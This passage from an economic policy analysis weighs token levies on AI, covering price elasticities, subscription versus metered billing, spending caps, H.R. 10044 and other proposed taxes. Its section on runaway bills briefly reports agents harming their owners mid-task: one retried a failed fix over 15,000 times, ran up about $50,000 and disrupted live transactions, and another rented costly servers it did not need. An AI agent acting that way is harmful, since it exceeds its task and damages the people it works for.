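Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is limited scope for Jevons effects in the short run. This is useful for forecasting electricity demand or AI companies' revenue, but it is little reassurance about spam or unsupervised agents, because that harm depends on how much people use AI, not how much they spend on it. With an elasticity of 0.78, halving the price would increase use by 72% but reduce spending by 14%, so a government that tracked spending on AI would mistake growing use for a shrinking market.

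Some writers assume that the elasticity is above one without estimating it, as Pass (2026) does in the model of the inference market in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*. The case for a levy as a safety measure doesn't depend on this assumption, because a levy reduces use at any elasticity above zero. At a low elasticity, though, it mostly makes customers pay more for nearly the same number of tokens. If sellers pass on the whole of a 10% levy, customers' total bills rise by 2% at an elasticity of 0.78 and fall by 1% at 1.11.

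### A 10% levy compared with growth in use

A levy at rate τ, passed on in full, multiplies use by (1 + τ)^(−ε), where ε is the price elasticity of demand, expressed as a positive number. A 10% levy therefore cuts use by 7% at Lisk's elasticity of 0.78 and by 10% at Demirer and colleagues' 1.11. In Lisk's data, weekly use on OpenRouter tripled between late August 2025 and late February 2026, growing by about 4.4% a week. At that pace, use would return to its level before the levy in 12 to 17 days.

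The table also includes two more extreme elasticities. Lisk's equations imply 0.11 when all prices rise together, and attributing all of OpenRouter's growth to the falling price of ability gives 2.9.

| Elasticity | Fall in use from a 10% levy | Days of growth to make up for it | Fall in use from a 100% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1% | 2 | 7% |
| 0.78 | 7% | 12 | 42% |
| 1.11 | 10% | 17 | 54% |
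| 2.9 | 24% | 45 | 87% |

The two middle rows are the best supported, but they describe what a single seller would lose. For a levy on everyone, the true figure in the first few months is probably between the first row and the third. It may rise over several years as firms reconsider what they use AI for. The last column is less reliable than the others because the studies offer little evidence about price changes that large, apart from the discount on Terra and Luna.

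A levy still reduces use when demand is growing, just as it does when prices are falling. If use would otherwise have tripled in six months, a levy that reduces it by 10% leaves it at 2.7 times its starting level. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing tokens, treats such a reduction mainly as a drawback. It accepts that a tax might slow the growth in use and suggests delaying the tax until AI has begun to transform the economy. A government that wanted a levy for safety would, by waiting, give up the reduction in use during those years of growth.

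Stopping the growth in use would take a far larger levy. After six months like those in Lisk's data, the levy would have to reach about 170% of the price if the elasticity is 1.11 and about 320% if it is 0.78, while no realistic levy would be enough if it is 0.11.

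## How billing plans affect long autonomous runs

Many people who run agents pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra token costs them nothing until they reach the plan's usage limit. A levy could raise that fee by 10% without giving them any reason to end a run sooner. Customers billed per token would pay the levy at every step.

### The price of the next token

The average price of a token is the total bill divided by the number of tokens used. The marginal price is the cost of one more token, and it matters more to someone deciding whether to let an agent continue. In June 2026, Willison reported using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, on subscriptions that cost $100 each. Willison's average price was about a tenth of the metered rate, and the marginal price was zero.

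For the example agent whose context grows by 2,000 tokens a step, the 100th step costs 8 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's metered rates and the 400th costs 20 cents. Suppose the agent is stuck and each further step has a 1% chance of finishing a task worth $10, which makes the step worth 10 cents. A metered customer should then stop the run after 152 steps, or after 129 with a 10% levy. A subscriber with allowance to spare has no reason to stop it, with or without a levy on the monthly fee.

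A usage limit does give customers some reason to conserve tokens, since tokens used on one task aren't available for another. But that reason disappears if the customer has more allowance than work, or if the allowance is about to expire. When Anthropic was planning to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions in July, Willison wrote that a lot of people were losing sleep trying to make the most of it first.

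Metered customers can't follow the stopping rule exactly either, because they don't know in advance what a run will cost. Bai and colleagues found that two runs of the same task could differ by a factor of 30 in tokens, although the most expensive of four runs typically used about twice as many as the cheapest. When they asked models to predict their own token use, the predictions were too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) described the same programming tasks in several ways, from raw test output to a full account of the fix, but changing the description did not reduce the variation between runs.

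Customers who try to lower their bills may not succeed. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that shortening the output tools returned to an agent removed an estimated 38% of those tokens, but the bill rose by 7%.

The supplier's default settings also affect token use. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a supplier that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. Users can accept the default, choose their own amount or leave. At a given price, each user either rejects every default or accepts any within a certain range, so the supplier can often change how many tokens users consume without changing the price.

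### Token budgets and menus of plans

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, work out which plans would earn a supplier the most. The first version of the paper, *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), sets out the basic model. A customer has many tasks, and using *x* input tokens and *y* output tokens on a task gives a benefit of *w* · *v*(*x*, *y*), where *w* is the value of getting the task right. More tokens always help, but each helps less than the one before. A customer who pays *p* per input token keeps adding them until

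*w* · ∂*v*/∂*x* = *p*,

which means that the last token is worth just what it costs. If *p* is zero, the customer never reaches that point and adds tokens until something else intervenes, such as a usage limit.

The supplier can't see what each customer's tasks are worth. Bergemann and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, it doesn't need to, because a single number sums up a customer's demand. If a customer has *s* tasks of equal value, that number is

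θ = *w* · *s*^(1−α−β),

where α and β are the percentage improvements in the result from 1% more input and output tokens. If α and β add up to 0.5, a customer with four times as many tasks wants the same total budget as one whose tasks are each twice as valuable. The supplier can therefore offer a menu of token budgets and let customers choose. This makes the plans simple to sell, but it also means that a harmful task and a harmless one of the same value get the same terms.

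In the most profitable plan, customers commit to a budget and spend it on tokens priced at marginal cost, the supplier's cost of processing one more token. *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) describes three forms of this plan. Customers can buy credits and stop when the credits run out, promise a minimum monthly spend in return for lower token prices, or pay a subscription plus a charge per token. Heavy users pay more in total but may pay less per token.

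If nobody else is harmed, the efficient price of a token is its marginal cost. A flat subscription makes the next token free, so subscribers run some steps that are worth less to them than they cost the supplier. Moving those customers to metered billing would raise their marginal price from zero to the full rate, a much larger change than adding 10% to a price they already pay.

### Anthropic and OpenClaw

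OpenClaw, an open-source program created by Peter Steinberger, lets people run agents around the clock. Many of its users ran it on Claude subscriptions, which cost between $20 and $200 a month. From April 4, 2026, Anthropic required these subscribers to pay for that use separately, by the token.

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, said that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic had to manage its capacity. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running and that one copy could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens in a day. Only the heaviest users can have used that much. If every copy had used $1,000 a day, the total would have been $135 million a day, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent roughly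 $110 million a day on all its computing and infrastructure that summer, after it had grown.

The Next Web puts the new cost at 50 cents to $2 per task and reports that some users faced bills 10 to 50 times higher than before. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee and offered up to 30% off prepaid use. Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, stayed in the subscriptions, so subscribers who used it still paid nothing extra per task.

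No published figures show whether OpenClaw use fell, or by how much. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that some users were looking into running models on their own machines. OpenRouter's traffic grew sixfold between March and October, which does not suggest that agent use fell overall, but some of the growth may have come from users Anthropic had cut off. Elasticity estimates can't be used to calculate the change, because they rely on percentage changes in price, which are undefined for users whose marginal price had been zero.

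The policy lasted about ten weeks at most. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would let subscribers use outside agents again but would meter that use separately. According to Zed, which makes a code editor, subscribers would get a monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on their plan. Once the credit ran out, they would pay metered rates or their requests would stop. Subscribers objected, and some said they were switching to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which was free for two months for new business customers. On June 15, the day the meter was due to start, Anthropic paused the change. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that third-party apps still draw on subscription limits.

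Anthropic was trying to charge for something a competitor offered for free. A levy on every supplier would avoid that problem, but only if suppliers passed it on as a per-token charge rather than a higher monthly fee.

### Metering and usage limits at other coding tools

GitHub made a more lasting change to how it bills for its coding assistant, Copilot. It used to charge by the request, however long the agent then worked. GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same. Because extra steps within a request were free, customers had a reason to pack as much work as possible into one long run.

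In April 2026, GitHub tightened its limits on tokens per session and per week and stopped accepting new individual subscribers. On June 1, it began charging for every kind of token, including cached ones. Subscription fees stayed the same, and the $10 plan now includes $10 of use. At Fable 5.2's rates, that would pay for one 100-step run of the agent described earlier, with about $4 left over. Customers who used up their allowance could previously continue on a cheaper model, but now they must buy more credit or stop.

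GitHub customers who paid monthly moved to metered billing on June 1, while those who had paid for a year kept per-request billing until their plans expired. GitHub could compare how long agents ran in the two groups, although the comparison would be imperfect because it also made some models count as more requests for the annual customers on the same day. It has not published this comparison or any figures on use before and after the change.

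Companies have loosened usage limits as well as tightened them. In July, OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour limit from several of its plans, and Anthropic extended a 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits. Willison thought competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had forced Anthropic to keep Fable 5 in its subscriptions. The companies set these limits according to their spare capacity and rivals' offers, so a limit that happens to restrain risky runs one month may be removed the next.

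*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) warns that billing could distort researchers' data on agents, because flat and metered plans may lead to radically different use in open-source and commercial projects. It doesn't measure the difference.

### Employers that reward token use

A price has less effect when the person running the agent doesn't pay it. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", a trend among technology executives of rating employees by how many tokens they use. An employee in such a company may benefit from a run that accomplishes nothing. The marginal price to the employee is then effectively negative, and a modest levy on the employer would not change that.

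Large bills have made some employers more careful. By May 2026, Uber and the software company ServiceNow had used up their token budgets for the year. Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool. Willison calculates that an engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's American software engineers. With a 10% levy, $1,500 would buy 9% fewer tokens, but only employees who reached the limit would notice.

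Tasks are also getting longer. The research firm Gartner estimates that a reasoning agent costs about five times as much to run as a basic chatbot, and that the cost rises as the work gets more complex. TechRadar's *'There is no reliable, economical one-size-fits-all model on the horizon'* reports Gartner's view that companies spend the savings from cheaper tokens on more elaborate agents. Gartner also forecasts that AI coding could cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026).

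Agents' token use varies too widely for a single multiple to describe it well. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), agents trying to make software run faster used between 0.35 million and 1.69 million tokens per task, with each kind of token weighted by its price. Both extremes used a DeepSeek model, so most of the difference came from the program that controlled it. The most expensive combination of model and program also had the worst score. *Beyond Code Generation* cites an average of 27.2 million tokens on SWE-Marathon, a set of long coding tasks, with some runs far above that. One of Willison's own coding sessions with Fable 5 used 55.9 million tokens and would have cost $74 at metered rates.

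Subscriptions can support far longer projects. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) reports a physics calculation that agents carried out over about two months. At list prices, the tokens would have cost about as much as the project's conventional computing, which the paper values at $6,000 to $20,000. The physicists used a subscription. Even on the most expensive plan Willison mentions, at $500 a month, one subscription would have cost about $1,000 for the two months.

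### Runaway bills and spending caps

The best-known runaway bills come from metered services, even though metering is supposed to discourage waste. A price per step discourages waste only if someone is watching the spending. A looping agent on a subscription stops when it reaches the usage limit, but on a metered account without a cap, it can continue until the customer's credit runs out.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial company had given an agent access to its billing databases so it could correct errors in the accounts. When the agent's tool failed to fix a corrupted record, the agent kept trying. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. If the charges accumulated evenly,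 a $500 cap would have stopped it within 36 seconds, after about 150 calls.

Some prepaid balances and spending alerts look like caps but don't stop a run. In *The token wallet that refilled itself* (2026), Churchill describes a software executive whose agent spent $1,000 on tokens over a weekend. The agent drew on a prepaid balance, but the account automatically charged the executive's card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that OpenAI's spending alerts only notify the customer, who must turn on a separate hard limit to make requests fail.

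Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that every metered service should have a hard limit unless the customer chooses to remove it. A warning email is little use to someone who is asleep while an agent spends thousands of dollars. The main objection is that businesses don't want their websites to fail when they exceed a budget. Willison expects most businesses would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, and would let the others tick a box to accept the risk.

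Suppliers have begun to offer such limits. Google Cloud introduced monthly caps in July 2026, and Amazon's AWS began offering them to some customers in September. Torii (2026) reports that OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in the year and restored them on July 22. Dust's *Daily Spending Cap for API Usage* describes a cap that is on by default, at $1,000 a day for a standard account. If Dust's tracking system fails, Dust blocks requests until tracking resumes.

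Monthly caps limit total spending, but one runaway agent can still use up the whole month's allowance. AWS also lets customers cap a single run. *Agent Contracts* (2026) tested formal budgets for agents and reports 90% fewer tokens in repetitive workflows, with some loss of quality. That loss may often be small. When Bai and colleagues ran the same task four times, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off.

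### How much harm a cap prevents

A cap stops a loop whatever its cause, which a levy can't do. It also works when the person using the tokens isn't the one paying. Willison describes a market where resellers get tokens through stolen credit cards and unprotected chatbots. The price doesn't deter the thieves, but the owner's cap still limits how much they can take.

A cap protects only against the charges it counts. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented five large servers for a job that a $10-a-month machine could have done. Its owner owed $6,531 after 24 hours, though AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. A cap on tokens would not have counted those charges. Torii also points out that each supplier's cap covers only what that supplier sells, so an agent with accounts at three suppliers has three separate limits.

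A dollar cap also allows very different amounts of activity depending on the model. Dust's cap of $1,000 a day would pay for about 160 runs of 100 steps at Fable 5.2's rates, or about 6,100 at GPT-6 Luna's. As prices fall, the same cap allows more steps each year unless someone lowers it.

Even a cap on steps limits the length of a run rather than the damage it can do. At the one-in-a-thousand risk per step assumed earlier, stopping a run at 100 steps instead of 400 would lower the chance of a serious mistake from 33% to about 10%, but a customer who restarted the job three times would be back at 33%. An agent can also delete a database in one step, for a few cents. The accounting agent had permission to change billing records from its first call, so restricting that permission might have prevented more harm than a $500 cap. A cap can cause damage itself if it stops an agent after it has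 deleted the old records but before writing the new ones.

A default cap would do little to stop deliberate misuse. Willison's proposal would protect customers from unintended bills, but an attacker who plans to spend $10,000 could opt out of the cap. To limit attackers, a supplier or government would need a cap that customers couldn't remove, which would also stop many legitimate long runs.

No public evidence shows whether flat subscriptions lead to more accidents than metered billing, or whether accidents become rarer when customers adopt caps. The studies of token use record tokens, costs and whether the agent solved its task, but not whether it harmed anyone. The incidents described here came to light partly because the bills were so large. A short run that leaked a customer's data for 50 cents would not be noticed that way. Suppliers would have to record incidents alongside each run's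 length and billing plan to find out whether billing affects risky runs in particular.

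## The token levies that have been proposed

Most people who have proposed a token levy want the revenue to pay for jobs or benefits for workers displaced by AI. One mainly wants to save energy. None of the plans described here would charge a higher rate for more dangerous use.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggested a levy in a 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, in which he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The table also lists plans from Gabriel Weinberg (founder of the search company DuckDuckGo), the investor Mark Cuban, and several Democratic politicians. It includes a bill before Congress, H.R. 10044, and an analysis by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood.

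| Proposal | Charge | Who would pay | Exempt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | About 3% of revenue from model use | AI companies | None named | Redistribution if AI causes job losses |
| Gabriel Weinberg | 10% of token charges | Customers, through leading AI companies | None named | Support for displaced workers |
| Mark Cuban, May 2026 | Under 50 cents per million tokens | Commercial AI providers | Open-source models and models run on personal devices | Energy efficiency, debt reduction, worker support |
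| Alex Bores, April 2026 | "Modest", no rate given | Not specified | None named | A dividend for the public |
| Tom Steyer, May 2026 | A "fraction of a cent" per unit of data | Big technology companies | Non-corporate use | A state investment fund and jobs |
| Mallory McMorrow, May 2026 | No rate given | Companies that use AI | Personal use | Retraining and public benefits |
| H.R. 10044, August 2026 | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is larger | Large AI companies | Some research and nonprofit use | Public jobs |
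| Korinek and Lockwood, January 2026 | No rate given | Consumers | Business use | Replacing lost taxes on wages |

### Levies from business leaders

Amodei's proposed "token tax" is a tax on revenue. According to Axios, the government would receive perhaps 3% of the money an AI company makes each time someone uses a model. Amodei acknowledged that this was against his economic interest and, according to The Decoder, thought it could raise trillions of dollars. At 3%, raising $1 trillion a year would take about $33 trillion of AI revenue, more than the output of the American economy in 2025. By June 2026, Amodei's emphasis had changed. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports a call to tax "relevant companies" or raise the capital gains tax, if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor.

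*Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* proposes a 10% tax, a rate Weinberg chose because it roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes. His company, DuckDuckGo, buys tokens and would be willing to pay the tax. Weinberg wants the government to start collecting it immediately, hold the money in a protected fund for displaced workers, and decide later how to spend it, since nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs.

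Even if a token tax matched the payroll tax rate, a firm could still save on tax by automating a job, though less than it does now. For example, a firm that replaced a $60,000 employee with $10,000 worth of tokens would stop paying $6,000 in payroll tax and start paying $1,000 in token tax. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Bill Gates has made a similar case for taxing tokens and robots. Gates said the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

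Cuban argues for a token levy mainly as a way to save electricity. Digital Today reports that he wants a charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens to push companies toward caching, better routing of requests and other ways of saving energy. The charge would raise about $10 billion a year at first, which the government could use to reduce its debt or help workers.

A charge on every token would not reward most of these savings. Caching doesn't reduce the number of tokens, so it would not lower a company's tax unless the law exempted cached tokens. Sending easy work to a small model also saves energy, but its tokens would be taxed at the same rate as a large model's. The levy would reward only techniques that use fewer tokens, such as shorter prompts.

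Cuban's revenue estimate of $10 billion a year is more plausible. At the full 50 cents, raising that much would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year, or about 385 trillion a week. OpenRouter alone handled 164 trillion a week in October 2026, so the levy could now raise considerably more than Cuban forecast, depending on which tokens were exempt.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, objected that AI companies already have enough reason to be efficient, and that the tax would make foreign models more attractive. He also expected the government to build a system for tracking all AI use. The first objection is only partly right, because companies pay for their electricity but may not pay for the strain they put on the grid. A tax on electricity would address that strain more directly than a tax on tokens.

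### Levies from political campaigns

The politicians' plans are less specific about rates. While running for governor of California, Steyer (2026) promised in *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* to ask voters to approve a token tax on corporate AI use. The tax would be "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed by Big Tech", and the money would go into a state investment fund and a jobs program.

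Steyer's fraction of a cent could be a very large tax if it applies to each token. A hundredth of a cent per token is $100 per million tokens, two and a half times the output price of Claude Fable 5.2. Cuban's 50 cents per million tokens is one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token. Steyer's wording would allow a tax high enough to end most corporate use, though he presumably intended a tiny charge.

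Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, made AI and jobs a central issue in a campaign for the U.S. Senate. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes two charges that McMorrow proposed. Companies that automate jobs would pay for apprenticeships and retraining, and all companies using AI would pay a token tax to support Medicaid and SNAP, the federal food aid program. NOTUS's *AI Is Scaring American Workers. Mallory McMorrow Sees An Opportunity* mentions only one tax, on large corporations' use of AI, which would fund the apprenticeships. McMorrow left the race in July, before the primary.

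Bores's token tax appears in an economic plan, even though Bores made AI safety a major part of a campaign for Congress and so is the candidate most likely to have thought of a levy as a safety measure. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that the tax would help fund a dividend, as would public stakes in AI companies and changes to the tax treatment of investment in AI that replaces workers.

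### How H.R. 10044 would work

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, or H.R. 10044, is the most detailed plan. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it on August 6, 2026, with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, explains that the tax would apply to certain companies that develop large AI models, modify them or sell access to them. Each year, a company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger:

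tax = max(*r*₁*V*, *r*₂*R*).

*V* is the fair market value of all the tokens the company processed. *R* is its revenue from AI services, plus the value of certain transactions with related companies. The rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ start at 2% and 3%.

For a company that sells all its tokens at metered prices, *V* and *R* are about the same. If both are $100 million, the token calculation gives $2 million and the revenue calculation gives $3 million, so the company pays $3 million. The token calculation applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue.

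Subscriptions could make the tax on tokens exceed the tax on revenue. Suppose a company earns $60 million from metered customers and $40 million from subscribers, and the subscribers use tokens that would cost $200 million at metered prices. *V* is then $260 million and *R* is $100 million. The company would owe $5.2 million on its tokens, more than the $3 million it would owe on its revenue. Each additional dollar's worth of tokens that subscribers used would add two cents to the company's tax, even though the subscribers paid nothing extra. Under a simple revenue tax like Amodei's, those extra tokens would not raise the company's tax.

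All this depends on how the Treasury defines fair market value. If it valued subscribers' tokens at what subscribers paid, *V* would seldom exceed *R*, and the bill would amount to a 3% tax on revenue.

In a New York Times interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar gives a different reason for using two measures. A company might redefine a token to avoid the tax, and taxing revenue as well would stop it. But the bill already offers some protection because it taxes the value of tokens, not their number. A company that made its tokens twice as large would sell half as many at twice the price, so their total value would stay the same. A fixed charge per token, like Cuban's, would be much easier to avoid this way.

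The rates rise with U-4, a measure of unemployment that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. They stay at 2% and 3% while U-4 is 5% or less; above that, they increase according to formulas in the bill. All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, local governments, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care and housing construction. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

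Under a special rule for open-weight models, the company that deploys the model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The rule makes sense for a tax meant to protect jobs, but as a safety measure it would miss a criminal group that ran an open-weight model on its own machines, since the group would not be replacing employees. The exclusion for some research could also be a safety problem, because some of the most dangerous knowledge in biology comes from legitimate research.

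At its starting rates, the bill would have little effect on how much AI people use. If companies passed on a 3% levy in full, use would fall by 2% to 3% at elasticities between 0.78 and 1.11, and by 0.3% at the elasticity of 0.11 that Lisk's equations imply for the whole market. If prices fell as fast as they did in Ramp's data, customers would be paying the original price again in about ten days.

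Casar does want the tax to affect behavior, though. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), published ten weeks before the bill, responds to the objection that a tax would slow AI adoption by calling this "a feature as much as a bug", because workers would have more time to adapt. The paper's version would have measured tokens and computing power instead of the bill's tokens and revenue, and would have charged big corporations more than individuals for using AI. Casar also suggested adjusting the rate as needed to create jobs as fast as AI eliminated them. A safety levy could similarly rise when fraud or serious accidents increased, but only if the government had reliable counts of both.

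The House has referred the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) to its Education and Workforce Committee and its Ways and Means Committee. PRIA lists no votes on the bill and three cosponsors, the last of whom joined on August 20. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire, and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

### Taxing consumers or businesses

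In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would tax almost the opposite group of users. They support a token tax on consumers, such as a fee per thousand words or images, but would exempt sales between businesses. The tax would cover consumer chatbots but not AI used in manufacturing or research.

Korinek and Lockwood argue that taxes on business purchases accumulate. If a software company pays tax on its tokens, it may charge a retailer more for its software. The retailer may then raise its own prices, and its customers pay sales tax on the higher price, so part of what they pay is tax on an earlier tax. The total depends on how many companies handled the product. A tax on the final sale avoids this and leaves businesses free to choose the cheapest way to produce things. For the same reason, Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on computing power, which they compare to taxing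 steel during the Industrial Revolution. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

Casar, Steyer and McMorrow want businesses to pay because businesses decide whether to replace workers. Korinek and Lockwood want to raise money while changing those decisions as little as possible. Both positions are reasonable given their aims, but exempting businesses would remove most of a levy's effect on autonomous runs, because companies pay for much of the long agent work on metered plans. A scammer could also register a company to qualify for the exemption.

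### A fixed charge or a percentage

Cuban's levy is specific, meaning a fixed sum per token, while Weinberg's is ad valorem, meaning a percentage of the price. Cuban's 50 cents per million tokens would add 500% to GPT-6 Luna's input price of $0.10 per million, but only 1% to GPT-6 Astra's output price of $50 per million. Weinberg's levy would add 10% to both.

The table applies the two levies to the chat answer, agent runs and scam messages described earlier. It shows the cost of the specific levy with and without an exemption for cached tokens, since Cuban's proposal leaves open whether they would be taxed.

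| Use | Bill before tax | 10% levy | 50 cents per million, all tokens | 50 cents per million, cached tokens exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chat answer, Fable 5.2 | $0.048 | $0.005 | $0.0006 | $0.0006 |
| Agent, 100 steps, Fable 5.2 | $6.12 | $0.61 | $5.97 | $0.13 |
| Agent, 400 steps, Fable 5.2 | $47.94 | $4.79 | $83.88 | $0.49 |
| One million scam messages, GPT-6 Luna | $170 | $17 | $250 | $250 |
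| One million scam messages, Fable 5.2 | $13,600 | $1,360 | $250 | $250 |

The specific levy would nearly double the cost of the 100-step run and add 175% to that of the 400-step run if it covered cached tokens, but only 2% and 1% if it exempted them. For long agent runs, the exemption therefore affects the cost far more than the choice between a rate of 30 cents and one of 50.

The form of the levy also affects which model customers choose. Fable 5.2's input price is 80 times GPT-6 Luna's. A specific levy of 50 cents on both would reduce that ratio to 14, so customers would have less reason to use the smaller model. A percentage levy would leave the ratio unchanged. A specific levy would therefore discourage cheap mass messaging, but it might also move some work to the most capable models, which could do more damage if misused.

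Suppliers would owe very different amounts of tax on the same subscriber under the two kinds of levy. The engineer who used 0.99 billion tokens in ten weeks with Claude Code would have generated $495 in tax at 50 cents per million tokens, or about $26 if cached tokens were exempt. A $100 monthly subscription costs about $230 over ten weeks, so a 10% levy on it would have come to $23 however long the agents ran. A per-token levy that included cached tokens would give the supplier a strong reason to tighten its usage limits, while a levy on the subscription fee would not.

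Falling prices widen the gap between the two kinds of levy. With no change in the law, Cuban's levy would have risen from 43% of the average price that Ramp's customers paid in March 2026 to 74% in September. Over the same six months, a 10% levy would have fallen from 11.5 cents to 6.8 cents per million tokens.

Opponents regard this as a serious flaw in specific levies. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, sets out the objection that a fixed charge would either become confiscatory as prices fell or raise less and less money if the government kept lowering it to match. It bases this on prices falling roughly 200-fold a year, far faster than even Epoch AI's thirteenfold estimate, but a slower decline would only delay the problem. The objection is a good one against a tax meant to raise money from a growing industry, but weaker against a tax on harm. If a scam message does the same damage whether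 its tokens cost a dollar or a cent, the charge on it should not fall with the price of tokens.

### Other taxes on AI and their purposes

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centers, ten on AI companies and products, five general tax reforms, four taxes on automation, three on data and two on chips. It treats a token tax and an AI revenue tax as separate options, and Amodei's "token tax" would count as a revenue tax. Ramzanali doesn't recommend any one of them, but notes that the leading AI companies pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. A tax on tokens or revenue would still collect money from them.

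If the aim is to save energy, lawmakers could tax it directly. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes H.R. 10102, which Representative Andrea Salinas introduced days after Casar's bill. It would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour for electricity used by data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. Unlike Cuban's levy, the tax would reward caching and the use of smaller models, because both save electricity. It would also cover open-weight models running in large data centers. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed taxing the gross receipts of data center operators, partly to help displaced workers, and planned to release a fuller draft in the fall.

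Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would instead impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and give the public part ownership of the companies. According to its opening findings, AI draws its value from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth. The bill calls this a tax on "systemically important AI activity", which could be mistaken for a measure against dangerous systems.

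Many tax experts prefer broader taxes. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are debating which tax to adopt before deciding what it should accomplish. They expect a specific tax on AI to slow its adoption without raising enough to solve the government's debt problem, and would rather change how the country taxes capital in general. A Tax Foundation commentary in Fortune (2026) goes further and calls taxes on tokens or computing counterproductive because they penalize companies for adopting new technology. Casar replies that revenue from an AI tax grows as AI use grows, whereas corporate profits may have little to do with AI.

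These objections would matter less if the levy were meant to improve safety, since it could do that without raising much money. Slower adoption would still be a drawback, because most of the work that a uniform levy discouraged would be harmless.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to treating a tax as a response to danger. Along with environmental damage and lost jobs, they count "systemic risks from rapid frontier development" among the costs that AI companies impose on others. They argue that each tax should match a particular harm, and they consider taxes on specific AI activities as well as taxes on profits and consumption. They also suggest that a tax could pay for regulators. Even a levy too small to change how much AI people use could reduce harm if the money paid for better testing and investigation. Cuban estimates that his tax would raise $10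 billion a year, which would pay for a great deal of both, but he would spend it on the debt or on workers. Casar wants "safety protocols" against out-of-control AI, but lists them separately from the tax.

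## Who would bear a levy, and how tokens would be counted

A levy reduces AI use only if it raises the price users pay. The law determines which company sends the money to the government, but that company may recover it from customers or accept a smaller profit. Economists call this division of the cost the incidence of the tax. Faivre and Cen point out that people often object to consumers paying a corrective tax, even though the higher price is how such a tax discourages the harmful activity. If suppliers paid the whole levy out of profits, the government would raise money but risky use would not fall.

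### How much of a levy reaches users

Pass-through is the share of a levy that reaches users as a higher price. Suppose a 10% levy raises the price users pay by *x*% and lowers the price suppliers keep by the remaining (10 − *x*)%. Users then buy about ε_D*x*% fewer tokens, where ε_D is the elasticity of demand. Suppliers offer about ε_S(10 − *x*)% fewer, where ε_S is the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the tokens they offer when the price they keep changes by 1%. Suppliers can sell only what users buy, so the two reductions must match:

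ε_D*x* = ε_S(10 − *x*).

Solving for *x* and dividing by 10 gives

pass-through = ε_S / (ε_S + ε_D).

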